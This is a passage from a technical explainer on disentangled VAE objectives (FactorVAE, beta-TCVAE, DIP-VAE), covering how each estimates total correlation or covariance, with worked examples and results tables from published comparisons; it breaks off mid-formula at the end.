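The standard version of beta-TCVAE sets $\alpha=\delta=1$ and varies only $\beta$. Since the ELBO already includes the total correlation with weight 1, FactorVAE gives it a total weight of $1+\gamma$. The two objectives are therefore identical when $\gamma=\beta-1$, and any difference between the methods comes from how they estimate the total correlation.

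The earlier toy examples show how this penalty differs from beta-VAE's. With three invented factors, each in its own dimension, a larger beta removed information, but a larger $\gamma$ would change nothing because total correlation was already zero. With four images, the separated and rotated codes had the same loss at every beta, but setting $\gamma=3$ raises only the rotated code's loss, by 2.08 nats.

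The tie breaks because the four codes form distinct clusters. If the aggregate posterior were exactly a standard normal distribution, every rotation of it would have zero total correlation, and neither objective would score one rotation better than another.

### Why total correlation is hard to compute

Computing total correlation directly requires $\log q(z)$ and every $\log q(z_j)$ at each code. Because $q(z)$ averages over the whole data set, each training step would need a pass through all the images for every code.

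Averaging over a batch of images instead of the whole data set can give a poor estimate of total correlation. When Kim and Mnih tried this on dSprites with ten latent dimensions, the estimate was negative even with 10,000 images in the batch, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. They traced the failure to the encoder's noise, which shrinks during training until the code distributions of different images hardly overlap. A code from an image outside the batch then has almost no density under the batch average, so the estimate of $\log q(z)$ becomes extremely negative. The single-dimension densities are much less affected because 10,000 images cover one axis closely.

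### FactorVAE: estimating a ratio with a classifier

FactorVAE trains a classifier on samples from $q(z)$ and $\bar q(z)=\prod_j q(z_j)$ to estimate the ratio $q(z)/\bar q(z)$, so it does not need to compute either density.

Encoding random images gives samples from $q(z)$. To sample from $\bar q(z)$, FactorVAE shuffles each dimension separately across a batch. For example, if three images have the codes $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_2,b_2)$ and $(a_3,b_3)$, shuffling the second dimension might give $(a_1,b_3)$, $(a_2,b_1)$ and $(a_3,b_2)$. Each dimension keeps the same set of values, but the two values in a code no longer come from the same image. With a large enough batch, the shuffled codes closely follow $\bar q(z)$.

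The classifier, called the discriminator, outputs the probability $D(z)$ that a code is real and not shuffled. If it sees equal numbers of both kinds, its best possible output is

$$D^*(z)=\frac{q(z)}{q(z)+\bar q(z)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathrm{TC}(z)=\mathbb E_{q(z)}\!\left[\log\frac{D^*(z)}{1-D^*(z)}\right].$$

This is known as the density-ratio trick. In the rotated code for the four images, each real code has probability 1/4, but after shuffling the same combination has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The best discriminator therefore outputs 2/3 for every real code. That corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so the estimate is log 2 = 0.693, which equals the true total correlation. Shuffling the separated code leaves its distribution unchanged, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the estimate is zero.

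FactorVAE trains the discriminator alongside the VAE. Each step has four parts:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a sampled code for each.
2. Update the encoder and decoder to raise the ELBO minus $\gamma$ times the average log-odds, holding the discriminator fixed.
3. Encode a second batch and shuffle each dimension across it.
4. Update the discriminator to tell the real codes of the first batch from the shuffled codes of the second.

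Kim and Mnih used batches of 64 images and a discriminator with six layers of 1,000 units, and trained for 300,000 steps on dSprites. Training an image generator against a discriminator is often unstable, partly because real and generated images can occupy regions that do not overlap. Kim and Mnih argue that codes have far fewer dimensions than images and overlap with their shuffled versions. They found training stable when the batches were large enough, although they had to tune the discriminator's learning rate for each data set.

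### An estimate that is too low

On dSprites, the discriminator's estimate was consistently below the true total correlation. A classifier that has only partly learned the difference between real and shuffled codes gives probabilities too close to one half. If it output 0.6 instead of 2/3 for the rotated code, the estimate would be 0.405 nats instead of 0.693. For this reason, Yang and colleagues consider the discriminator unsuitable for comparing total correlation between models, so they computed total correlation directly from large samples.

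Kim and Mnih nevertheless found that the true total correlation fell during training and ended lower when $\gamma$ was larger. This is plausible because training uses only how the log-odds change as the codes move. With a perfect discriminator, that change gives the exact gradient of total correlation. Changing the encoder also alters the two densities, but this effect averages to zero because a density integrates to one. If an imperfect discriminator's log-odds were 60% of the correct value everywhere, the gradient would have the right direction and 60% of the right length, and a larger $\gamma$ would make up the difference. But the error may not be uniform. A discriminator could miss one kind of dependence entirely, and the penalty would then leave it in the code.

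The underestimate also makes the identity $\gamma=\beta-1$ a poor guide to choosing settings. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=6$ for beta-TCVAE, which corresponds to $\gamma=5$, whereas Kim and Mnih got their best average score on dSprites with $\gamma=40$. The two groups used different networks and scores, so the estimators may not account for the whole gap. Chen and colleagues cited the underestimate when they searched FactorVAE weights from 1 to 80.

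### Beta-TCVAE: weighting the images in a batch

Beta-TCVAE estimates $q(z)$ without a second network. It uses the same batch that supplied the codes, so the image that produced a code is always included. Chen and colleagues derive the weights for this estimate by importance sampling, which corrects an average when its samples were drawn from the wrong distribution.

Let $n_1,\dots,n_M$ be the images in a batch of $M$, drawn at random with replacement from a data set of $N$. Averaged over all such batches, $\frac1M\sum_m q(z|n_m)$ equals $q(z)$. But the batches used in training contain the image $n^*$ that produced $z$. A particular random batch has probability $(1/N)^M$, and a batch with one place reserved for $n^*$ has probability $(1/N)^{M-1}$. The correction is the ratio of the two, $1/N$:

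$$q(z)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{m=1}^M q(z|n_m)\ \Big|\ n^*\text{ in the batch}\right].$$

The two sides are not equal because the right-hand side leaves out every batch without $n^*$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the codes in the batch gives the estimator, which Chen and colleagues call minibatch-weighted sampling:

$$\mathbb E_{q(z)}[\log q(z)]\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\log\left[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{k=1}^M q(z^{(i)}|n_k)\right].$$

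The same formula, applied to one dimension at a time, estimates each $\log q(z_j)$.

The weight $1/(NM)$ is too small for every image in the sum. The image that produced the code should have weight $1/N$. The other $M-1$ images stand in for the rest of the data set, so each should have a weight of about $1/M$. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues, 2019) points out that the factor $1/N$ only shifts the logarithm by a constant. The shift remains however large the batch is, but it does not affect the gradient. For total correlation in $d$ dimensions, the shifts add up to $(d-1)\log N$.

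Without this constant, the formula estimates the total correlation the codes would have if the batch were the entire data set. Kim and Mnih had tried the same fix, drawing the codes from the batch itself, after their first batch estimate turned negative. The resulting trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction was about the same as with beta-VAE.

### A batch of two images, worked by hand

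The four-image example is small enough to check the estimator. Here $N=4$ and $d=2$, so the constant is log 4, or 1.39. Let $g$ be the peak height of the encoder's distribution in one dimension. We only need to evaluate the densities at the mean codes, since the random noise cancels from the ratio.

Take the separated code and a batch with the top-left and bottom-right images, whose codes differ in both dimensions. At either code, only one image contributes to the sums. The joint density is $g^2/8$ and each single-dimension density is $g/8$, so the estimate is

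$$\log\frac{g^2/8}{(g/8)^2}=\log 8=2.08.$$

Subtracting the constant leaves 0.69 nats, although the true total correlation is zero. In these two images, horizontal position determines vertical position. Suppose the batch instead holds the top-left and bottom-left images, which share a horizontal position. The density of that dimension then doubles to $g/4$, the estimate drops to log 4, and subtracting the constant leaves zero.

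The next table gives the average over every possible batch of distinct images, in nats, with the constant removed.

| Code | Batch of 2 | Batch of 3 | All 4 images (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rotated | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

With only two images, the separated code still ranks first on average, but the measured gap between it and the other codes is a third of the true gap.

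### How the bias grows with the code

The identity $\mathrm{TC}(z)=\sum_j I(x;z_j)-I(x;z)$ explains what happens in larger codes. Within a batch of $M$ images, the mutual information between image and code cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 4.2 nats for 64 images and 7.6 for 2,048. A noise-free code with one dimension for each dSprites factor has a true total correlation of zero, but its individual dimensions together carry far more than 4.2 nats. A batch of 64 would therefore give a total correlation estimate of about 8 nats, and a batch of 2,048 about 6.

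This error affects the gradient. Once the code identifies every image in the batch, $I(x;z)$ is stuck at its maximum and contributes no gradient. The penalty then acts only on the sum of the single-dimension informations, which beta-VAE also penalises. That may be why Kim and Mnih's repaired estimate performed like beta-VAE.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, tested batch estimators on Gaussian codes whose total correlation they could calculate. One was Chen and colleagues' second estimator, stratified sampling, which corrects the weights so that the estimate of $q(z)$ is right on average, though the estimate of $\log q(z)$ is not. It was fairly accurate in fewer than four dimensions, but in larger codes its values were much too high when the true total correlation was low. Cheng and colleagues derive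 an error of roughly $(D-1)\log M$ for an independent code with $D$ active dimensions. If one dimension collapses to a nearly constant value, the error falls to roughly $(D-2)\log M$. Switching a dimension off can therefore lower the penalty even when the dimensions were already independent.

It is less clear how much this bias matters in training. Chen and colleagues found that stratified sampling gave results similar to those of the simpler estimator. They used large batches to limit the bias, 2,048 images according to Cheng and colleagues. In an appendix they varied the batch size on only one data set, rendered 3D faces, and at one value of beta, $\beta=6$. They found that smaller batches still worked and suggested that large ones may be unnecessary. Locatello and colleagues later used batches of 64 in their comparison, so their beta-TCVAE models had a more biased estimate than the original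 ones.

### Testing the other two weights

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the other parts of the KL term matter. Setting $\alpha=0$, which removes the penalty on mutual information, made no significant difference to the balance between disentanglement and the ELBO. They kept $\alpha=1$ so that the objective would remain a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. They also relaxed the dimension-wise KL by replacing the Gaussian prior with one that could learn a different shape for each dimension, but this brought no significant improvement either.

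Chen et al. concluded that the weight on total correlation is the one worth tuning. Their result for $\alpha$, the weight on the mutual information between images and codes, may partly reflect the estimator. When the codes identify every image in the batch, the estimated mutual information is constant, so $\alpha$ has no effect on training.

In a related test, Kim and Mnih replaced the product of marginals in FactorVAE's penalty with the prior. This variant penalises the whole mismatch between $q(z)$ and a standard normal, and it scored somewhat lower for disentanglement on dSprites. Both groups' results therefore support penalising dependence rather than the exact shape of each dimension's distribution.

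### The evidence offered in 2018

Kim and Mnih claimed that FactorVAE gives better disentanglement than beta-VAE for the same reconstruction quality. They measured disentanglement with a new metric, now called the FactorVAE score, which is based on whether the factor held fixed can be identified from the latent dimension that varies least. On dSprites, with ten random seeds per setting, the best average score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE ($\gamma=40$) and 0.73 for beta-VAE ($\beta=4$), both with a reconstruction error of around 45.

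Their second data set, 3D Shapes, contains 480,000 rendered images of an object in a room, with six factors: the object's shape and size, the viewing orientation, and the colours of the floor, wall and object. The two methods had similar best average scores, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error, 3,515 ($\gamma=36$) against 3,570 ($\beta=24$). The best run of each method scored a perfect 1.00, but across seeds both had trouble separating shape from size.

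FactorVAE was not better in every respect. Kim and Mnih estimated the log-likelihood of the data under the models with the best disentanglement. On dSprites it was −51.9 for FactorVAE, −46.1 for beta-VAE and −43.3 for an ordinary VAE, where higher is better. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE scored higher than beta-VAE, at −3,520 compared with −3,534.

Chen and colleagues reported that beta-TCVAE gave higher MIG than beta-VAE at a comparable ELBO on dSprites and 3D faces. Of the methods they tried, it also had the highest median MIG across random seeds, though about half the runs could still score poorly. The best single runs on dSprites were almost equal, at 0.53 for beta-TCVAE and 0.50 for beta-VAE, so the new objective mainly improved the chance of a good run. On rendered chairs, beta-TCVAE also captured two subtle properties that beta-VAE did not, the material of the chair and the rotation of a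 swivel chair's legs. This fits the idea that beta-TCVAE removes less information than beta-VAE.

Their comparison with FactorVAE is weaker evidence. They gave FactorVAE twice as many training steps, but on dSprites they used fully connected networks, and FactorVAE did worse than beta-VAE. Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, also used fully connected networks on dSprites, but FactorVAE scored highest of all their methods on the FactorVAE metric. Their discriminators were trained for 500 batches before the main training began and then updated several times per step. The earlier failure may therefore have come from how the discriminator was trained, since FactorVAE's ideal objective is the same as beta-TCVAE's.

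Chen and colleagues also plotted average MIG against average total correlation for different values of beta, with 40 seeds per value. The relationship was strongly negative for beta-TCVAE and weaker for beta-VAE. They took this as evidence that independence leads to disentanglement. But beta changes both quantities, and averaging over seeds hides whether, at a fixed beta, runs with lower total correlation have higher MIG.

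### Other measures of dependence

Xiao and Wang (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation*, object to the use of the KL divergence. It ignores distance, so two distributions that do not overlap have an infinite divergence even if they are almost in the same place. Such differences can easily arise by chance in a batch. Xiao and Wang replace total correlation with the Wasserstein distance between $q(z)$ and the product of its marginals. This is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A second network estimates it from real and shuffled codes, much as in FactorVAE.

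The comparison of the methods used three data sets, with five seeds and four regularisation strengths each. The table gives the FactorVAE score and the reconstruction error of each method at its best strength.

| Method | Cars3D | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.919 / 1,412.5 | 0.607 / 45.5 | 0.968 / 3,553.7 |
| FactorVAE | 0.930 / 1,462.0 | 0.738 / 22.6 | 0.957 / 3,548.3 |
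| Beta-TCVAE | 0.909 / 1,452.5 | 0.755 / 27.2 | 0.939 / 3,521.6 |
| Wasserstein version | 0.939 / 1,396.8 | 0.685 / 13.8 | 0.988 / 3,520.7 |

The Wasserstein version reconstructed best on all three data sets, but on dSprites it scored below both methods that penalise total correlation. The standard deviations of the scores range from 0.02 to 0.07, so most of the differences on Cars3D and 3D Shapes are too small to rank the methods. The advantage over beta-VAE that Kim and Mnih reported for FactorVAE is clear only on dSprites. On Cars3D, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE had larger reconstruction errors than beta-VAE.

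Yeats and colleagues instead blame the number of dimensions. They trained a discriminator to recover the density of a Gaussian distribution by comparing it with uniform noise, and the method failed above about eight dimensions. FactorVAE's limit may be different, because it compares real codes with shuffled codes, which resemble the real ones much more than uniform noise does. But when Yeats and colleagues raised the number of latent dimensions on dSprites from 10 to 20, FactorVAE did worse on all four scores they used. A larger penalty weight reversed most of the decline, as one would expect if the discriminator's estimate had become weaker.

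Their alternative, the Gaussian Channel Autoencoder, minimises dual total correlation:

$$\mathrm{DTC}(z)=H(z)-\sum_j H(z_j\,|\,\text{all other dimensions}).$$

Dual total correlation, like total correlation, is zero only when the dimensions are independent. Its gradient requires only the distribution of each dimension given the others, and a separate small discriminator learns this for each dimension. The scores were about the same with 10 and 20 dimensions. When Yeats and colleagues minimised dependence directly, the dimensions became independent but their variances fluctuated during training. The improvement in scores also required weighting each dimension's term by its scale.

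Another approach estimates total correlation from bounds on mutual information between smaller sets of variables. *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds* (2023) finds that these estimates are also biased and proposes a correction learned from examples with known total correlation.

### Independent dimensions that are not disentangled

Kim and Mnih acknowledged in 2018 that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors, so even a perfect estimate of it would not guarantee disentanglement. Low total correlation in the sampled code also does not ensure low total correlation in the mean code. Cheng and colleagues proved that when the mean code is Gaussian, its total correlation can be arbitrarily large while that of the sampled code stays below a fixed bound.

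Cheng and colleagues also found codes that were informative and nearly independent but still split a factor between dimensions. For example, if a factor has four equally common colours, one dimension could separate the first two from the last two, and another could separate the odd-numbered colours from the even-numbered ones. The two dimensions are independent, so their total correlation is zero, but both change with colour. To look for this in trained models, they used a version of FactorVAE that keeps the encoder's noise small, so that sampled and mean codes nearly coincide. On 3D Shapes, the two dimensions most closely related to object colour explained 23% and 17% of its variance, and the correlation between them was only 0.017. By contrast, one dimension explained 97% of the variance in orientation, and the next explained almost none.

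The opposite problem arises when a factor needs two dependent dimensions. An angle that runs through a full circle has no beginning or end, so a single dimension encoding it must jump somewhere. Two dimensions that trace a circle avoid the jump, but knowing one nearly determines the other, so a penalty on total correlation discourages this. Chen, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE*, allow for such cases by dividing the dimensions into groups of equal size and penalising only the dependence between groups. With one dimension per group, this objective is beta-TCVAE's. They trained more than 100,000 models on five data sets and found that in most settings larger groups made better use of the network's capacity. But the group size is a further hyperparameter, and the same size applies to all factors, which may need different numbers of dimensions.

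## Matching covariances: DIP-VAE, and the objectives side by side

FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE both estimate total correlation, and their estimates can be far from the true value. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) instead penalised covariances, which can be computed directly from a batch of codes. They called the method DIP-VAE, for "disentangled inferred prior", because they call the aggregate posterior $q(z)$ the inferred prior.

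### Why match the aggregate posterior to the prior

The VAE's prior has independent dimensions. If the codes of the whole data set followed the prior, their dimensions would be independent too. Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary training already pushes in this direction. The gap between $\log p(x)$ and the ELBO is $\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))$, and because the KL divergence is convex, averaging both distributions over the images cannot increase it:

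$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\mathbb E_{p(x)}[p(z|x)]\big)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))\big].$$

If the decoder reproduces the data distribution exactly, the averaged posterior $\mathbb E_{p(x)}[p(z|x)]$ is the prior, so a VAE with exact inference would also have $q(z)=p(z)$. Kumar and colleagues think this is why ordinary VAEs partly disentangle simple data such as MNIST. They suggest that VAEs fail on harder data because the decoder may fit the images badly, which moves the averaged posterior away from the prior, or because training may stop at a poor solution where $q(z|x)$ is still far from $p(z|x)$.

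Raising beta is a crude remedy. As *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) points out, a heavier KL term tends to make some latent dimensions collapse to the prior. Beta-VAE pulls the code distribution of every single image towards mean 0 and variance 1. But $q(z)$ can match the prior even when each image has its own narrow distribution, as long as the distributions together fill the right shape. Kumar and colleagues therefore penalise only the aggregate:

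$$\mathrm{ELBO}-\lambda\,D\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions. With the KL divergence as $D$, the penalty would be the sum of total correlation and the dimension-wise KL, as *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* notes. The objective would then be the general form of beta-TCVAE with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\delta=1+\lambda$.

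### Why moments replace the divergence

The KL divergence between $q(z)$ and the prior has no closed form. Kumar and colleagues considered training a third network to estimate it, but this would make training adversarial, with the instability seen in adversarial image generators. A Wasserstein distance would also need a third network. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average features of samples from two distributions, would not need one, but they expected it to make training on small batches difficult. However, Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) report in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* that MMD works particularly well with standard normal distributions and generally trains stably, although it requires choosing the features.

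Kumar and colleagues settled on matching the covariance of $q(z)$ to that of the prior, which is the identity matrix. The covariance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]=\mathbb E_{p(x)}[\Sigma(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)],$$

where $\Sigma(x)$ is the diagonal matrix of the encoder's noise variances $\sigma_j^2(x)$. The noise contributes only to the diagonal, so all correlation between dimensions comes from the means.

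A short expansion shows how closely this substitute follows the original target. If $q(z)$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $I+E$, where $E$ is small, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{tr}\,E-\log\det(I+E)\big)\approx\tfrac14\sum_{i,j}E_{ij}^2.$$

The sum of squared deviations from the identity is thus about four times the KL divergence. The approximation depends on $q(z)$ being nearly Gaussian. Kim and Mnih noted that matching covariances leaves the mean and the higher moments unconstrained. The ordinary KL term still pulls the mean towards zero, but the covariance penalty does not make $q(z)$ Gaussian.

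### DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II

DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariance of the mean codes. Writing $C^\mu=\mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)]$, it maximises

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\ne j}\big(C^\mu_{ij}\big)^2-\lambda_d\sum_i\big(C^\mu_{ii}-1\big)^2.$$

DIP-VAE-II has the same form but uses the covariance of the sampled codes, $C^z=\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]$:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\ne j}\big(C^z_{ij}\big)^2-\lambda_d\sum_i\big(C^z_{ii}-1\big)^2.$$

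The off-diagonal terms are identical in the two objectives. An off-diagonal penalty alone would reward shrinking the codes. For example, halving every mean code reduces each covariance to a quarter and the penalty to a sixteenth. The diagonal terms are there to prevent this, and they work differently in the two objectives.

DIP-VAE-I requires the mean code of every dimension to have a variance near 1, so every dimension must respond to the images. A dimension whose mean never changes adds $\lambda_d$ nats to the loss. Giving its mean a variance of 1 removes this penalty and adds only half a nat to the KL term if the noise variance is also 1. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues set $\lambda_d=10\lambda_{od}$, so with $\lambda_{od}=10$ an unused dimension adds 100 nats. However, dSprites has five factors and the usual code has ten dimensions. Kumar and colleagues warn that when there are more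 dimensions than factors, DIP-VAE-I may split one factor across several dimensions. For example, if a position $s$ varies symmetrically around zero, one dimension could encode $s$ and another $s^2$. The two are uncorrelated, so with suitable scaling the penalty is zero, although both depend on the same factor.

In DIP-VAE-II, noise can supply the required variance, so a dimension with a constant mean and a noise variance of 1 satisfies the diagonal term exactly. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend this version when the code has more dimensions than the data has factors.

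The ratio between the two weights also matters, because away from its minimum the penalty can favour a correlated code over an uncorrelated one. Suppose two mean codes are uncorrelated and have variances 1.4 and 0.6. With $\lambda_d=10\lambda_{od}$, their DIP-VAE-I penalty is $3.2\lambda_{od}$. Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes both variances 1 and the covariance 0.4, which reduces the penalty to $0.32\lambda_{od}$.

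Both versions estimate the covariance from the current batch. Kumar and colleagues also tried a running average over batches but saw no significant improvement. Chance correlations within a batch make the sum of squared off-diagonal entries slightly too high. For ten independent dimensions with mean codes of unit variance, the expected excess is about $90/M$ for a batch of $M$ images. This is about 0.23 for the 400 images that Kumar and colleagues used on dSprites, and about 1.4 for the 64 that Locatello and colleagues used. The error is inversely proportional to the batch size and shrinks much faster than the error in batch estimates of total correlation.

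### The original experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared DIP-VAE with the ordinary VAE and beta-VAE on dSprites, CelebA and rendered chairs, using the network designs from the beta-VAE experiments. For the chairs, they showed only latent traversals. For dSprites and CelebA, they reported the BetaVAE score, reconstruction error per pixel, and their own Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score, which is high when one latent dimension predicts a factor much better than any other.

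| Method on dSprites | BetaVAE score | SAP | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 81.3 | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| Beta-VAE, $\beta=4$ | 80.7 | 0.081 | 0.0032 |
| Beta-VAE, $\beta=60$ | 95.7 | 0.550 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, $\lambda_{od}=10$ | 98.7 | 0.189 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}=5$ | 95.3 | 0.219 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}=500$ | 98.0 | 0.525 | 0.0079 |

The dSprites results only partly support Kumar and colleagues' claim that their objective creates no extra conflict between disentanglement and likelihood. DIP-VAE-I reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary VAE and had the best BetaVAE score, but its SAP was low. Its traversals also looked less disentangled than those of beta-VAE at $\beta=60$, even though that model turned every shape into a hazy blob. Reaching a SAP of 0.525 required DIP-VAE-II with a weight of 500, and its reconstruction error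 was more than four times that of the ordinary VAE, though still 30% below that of the beta-VAE with a similar SAP. Tschannen and colleagues consider some loss of reconstruction quality unsurprising, since any added penalty loosens the bound on the likelihood.

The DIP-VAE-II models on dSprites were also trained with a penalty on the third moments of $q(z)$, with a weight of 200, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the covariance penalty. Locatello and colleagues later left this term out because the original paper gave no implementation details for it.

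CelebA gave the clearest result in DIP-VAE's favour. The SAP values in this table appear to be percentages, since the score cannot exceed 1.

| Method on CelebA | BetaVAE score | SAP | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 7.5 | 0.35 | 0.0876 |
| Beta-VAE, $\beta=4$ | 8.1 | 0.48 | 0.0937 |
| Beta-VAE, $\beta=32$ | 6.4 | 3.72 | 0.1572 |
| DIP-VAE-I, $\lambda_{od}=2$ | 14.8 | 3.69 | 0.0904 |
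| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}=1$ | 7.1 | 2.94 | 0.0884 |
| DIP-VAE-II, $\lambda_{od}=80$ | 11.5 | 3.93 | 0.1477 |

DIP-VAE-I matched the SAP of the stronger beta-VAE with 42% less reconstruction error. Kumar and colleagues had expected it to do well on photographs of faces, which vary in enough ways to make use of every dimension. They also used a linear classifier to predict facial attributes from the mean codes. DIP-VAE-I was more accurate than the ordinary VAE on ten of the twelve attributes where the methods differed most, by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. Beta-VAE's accuracy on most attributes fell as beta rose.

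Both tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over random seeds. Such figures can also differ widely between studies. In the dSprites table, beta-VAE with $\beta=4$ did no better than the ordinary VAE on the BetaVAE score, whereas Higgins and colleagues had reported a 38-point advantage at the same $\beta$. The two groups used different classifiers for the score, and Higgins and colleagues left out their worst results.

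### Five small codes

Two-dimensional codes make the differences between the penalties easier to see. The first three codes below encode two Gaussian factors. Each of their dimensions has total variance 1, of which 0.1 is encoder noise, so its mean code has variance 0.9. The collapsed code matches the prior for every image. The four-point code places four equally common images at $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$, with noise standard deviation 0.01. Information quantities are in nats, and both DIP-VAE weights are 1.

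| Code | KL term | Mutual information | Total correlation | DIP-VAE-I penalty | DIP-VAE-II penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Aligned with the factors | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (b) Aligned code rotated by 45 degrees | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (c) Correlation of 0.6 | 2.303 | 2.079 | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| (d) Collapsed to the prior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (e) Four points | 9.210 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

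In the aligned code, each dimension carries $\tfrac12\log 10=1.151$ nats about its factor, and the KL term consists entirely of this information. Only DIP-VAE-I has a nonzero penalty, because the mean codes have variance 0.9 rather than 1.

Rotation changes none of these values, although both dimensions now mix the two factors. The aggregate posterior is a standard normal distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged, and a decoder can undo the rotation, as in the earlier four-image example. The six objectives therefore give the aligned and rotated codes the same values, but again only if the noise is equal in both dimensions. Locatello and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

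The correlated code has the same KL term as the aligned one, but 0.223 nats of it have moved from mutual information to total correlation. Beta-VAE and AnnealedVAE therefore penalise the two codes equally. FactorVAE with $\gamma=10$ would add 2.2 nats to the correlated code's loss, while DIP-VAE-II with the same weight, $\lambda_{od}=10$, would add 7.2.

The collapsed code contains no information, yet its KL term, total correlation and DIP-VAE-II penalty are all zero. In beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and DIP-VAE-II, only the reconstruction term discourages collapse. AnnealedVAE penalises it as soon as the target $C$ rises above zero. DIP-VAE-I adds a diagonal penalty of 2 before weighting, or 200 nats with $\lambda_d=100$. It penalises the collapse of a spare dimension as heavily as that of a useful one, which causes the splitting problem on dSprites.

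In the four-point code, the covariance is the identity (up to the tiny noise), so both DIP-VAE penalties are zero. But the dimensions are strongly dependent: if the first is at $\sqrt2$, the second must be at 0. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) similarly warns that, for VAEs generally, correct means and variances do not make $q(z)$ normal. The extra penalty on third moments would not help either, because the four points are symmetric about the origin and so their third moments are zero. The dependence first appears in the fourth moments, where the average of $z_1^2z_2^2$ is 0 instead of the 1 expected for independent dimensions with unit variance.

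The four-point code is essentially the rotated code for the four corner images discussed earlier. The separated code for those images has points at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and also has identity covariance. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE favour the separated code, but DIP-VAE's penalties are the same for both.

### The six objectives compared

Tschannen and colleagues write most objectives of this kind as the VAE loss plus two kinds of penalty, one on each image's code distribution and one on $q(z)$. Beta-VAE and AnnealedVAE penalise each image's code distribution, and the other four objectives penalise $q(z)$.

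| Objective | What it penalises | Estimation | Cost in reconstruction | What the penalty misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | The whole KL term, with weight $\beta$ | Exact formula for each image | High at large $\beta$, even if the dimensions are already independent | Correlation that leaves each dimension's own statistics unchanged; collapse |
| AnnealedVAE | Distance of the KL term from a rising target $C$ | Exact formula for each image | High if the final $C$ is too small for the factors, otherwise low | Correlation, as for beta-VAE; how the dimensions share the capacity |
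| FactorVAE | Total correlation of sampled codes | Discriminator comparing real and shuffled codes | None in theory once the dimensions are independent | Collapse; a factor split into independent parts; dependence confined to mean codes |
| Beta-TCVAE | Total correlation of sampled codes | Weighted densities within a batch | As for FactorVAE in theory, but the bias of small batches also penalises information | As for FactorVAE |
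| DIP-VAE-I | Difference between the covariance of mean codes and the identity | Covariance within a batch | Small in the 2017 results at low weights | Dependence without correlation; a factor split into uncorrelated parts |
| DIP-VAE-II | Difference between the covariance of sampled codes and the identity | Covariance within a batch, including the noise variances | Small at low weights, large at high ones | Dependence without correlation; collapse; strong correlation between mean codes with small variance |

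None of the six penalties refers to the factors themselves, and the rotated Gaussian code is a blind spot they all share.

### Combining the penalties

Since the penalties miss different things, they can be combined. *Variational Learning with Disentanglement-PyTorch* (2019) presents a software library for combining compatible loss terms, including those of DIP-VAE, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019) used this library in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*. They added AnnealedVAE's rising capacity target to six objectives and trained models with them on rendered images from MPI3D, using 20 latent dimensions. The two DIP-VAE versions had the best FactorVAE scores, 0.587 and 0.584, compared with 0.458 for beta-TCVAE, but came last on the sum of five normalised scores. DIP-VAE-II also used about twice as many dimensions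 as the other models, although it is the version that permits unused ones. Abdi and colleagues tuned each method separately, but they reported results for only one setting per method and acknowledged that their search was insufficient.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, merge three of the ideas in a method called bfVAE. It minimises

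$$-\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]+\beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|+\gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z),$$

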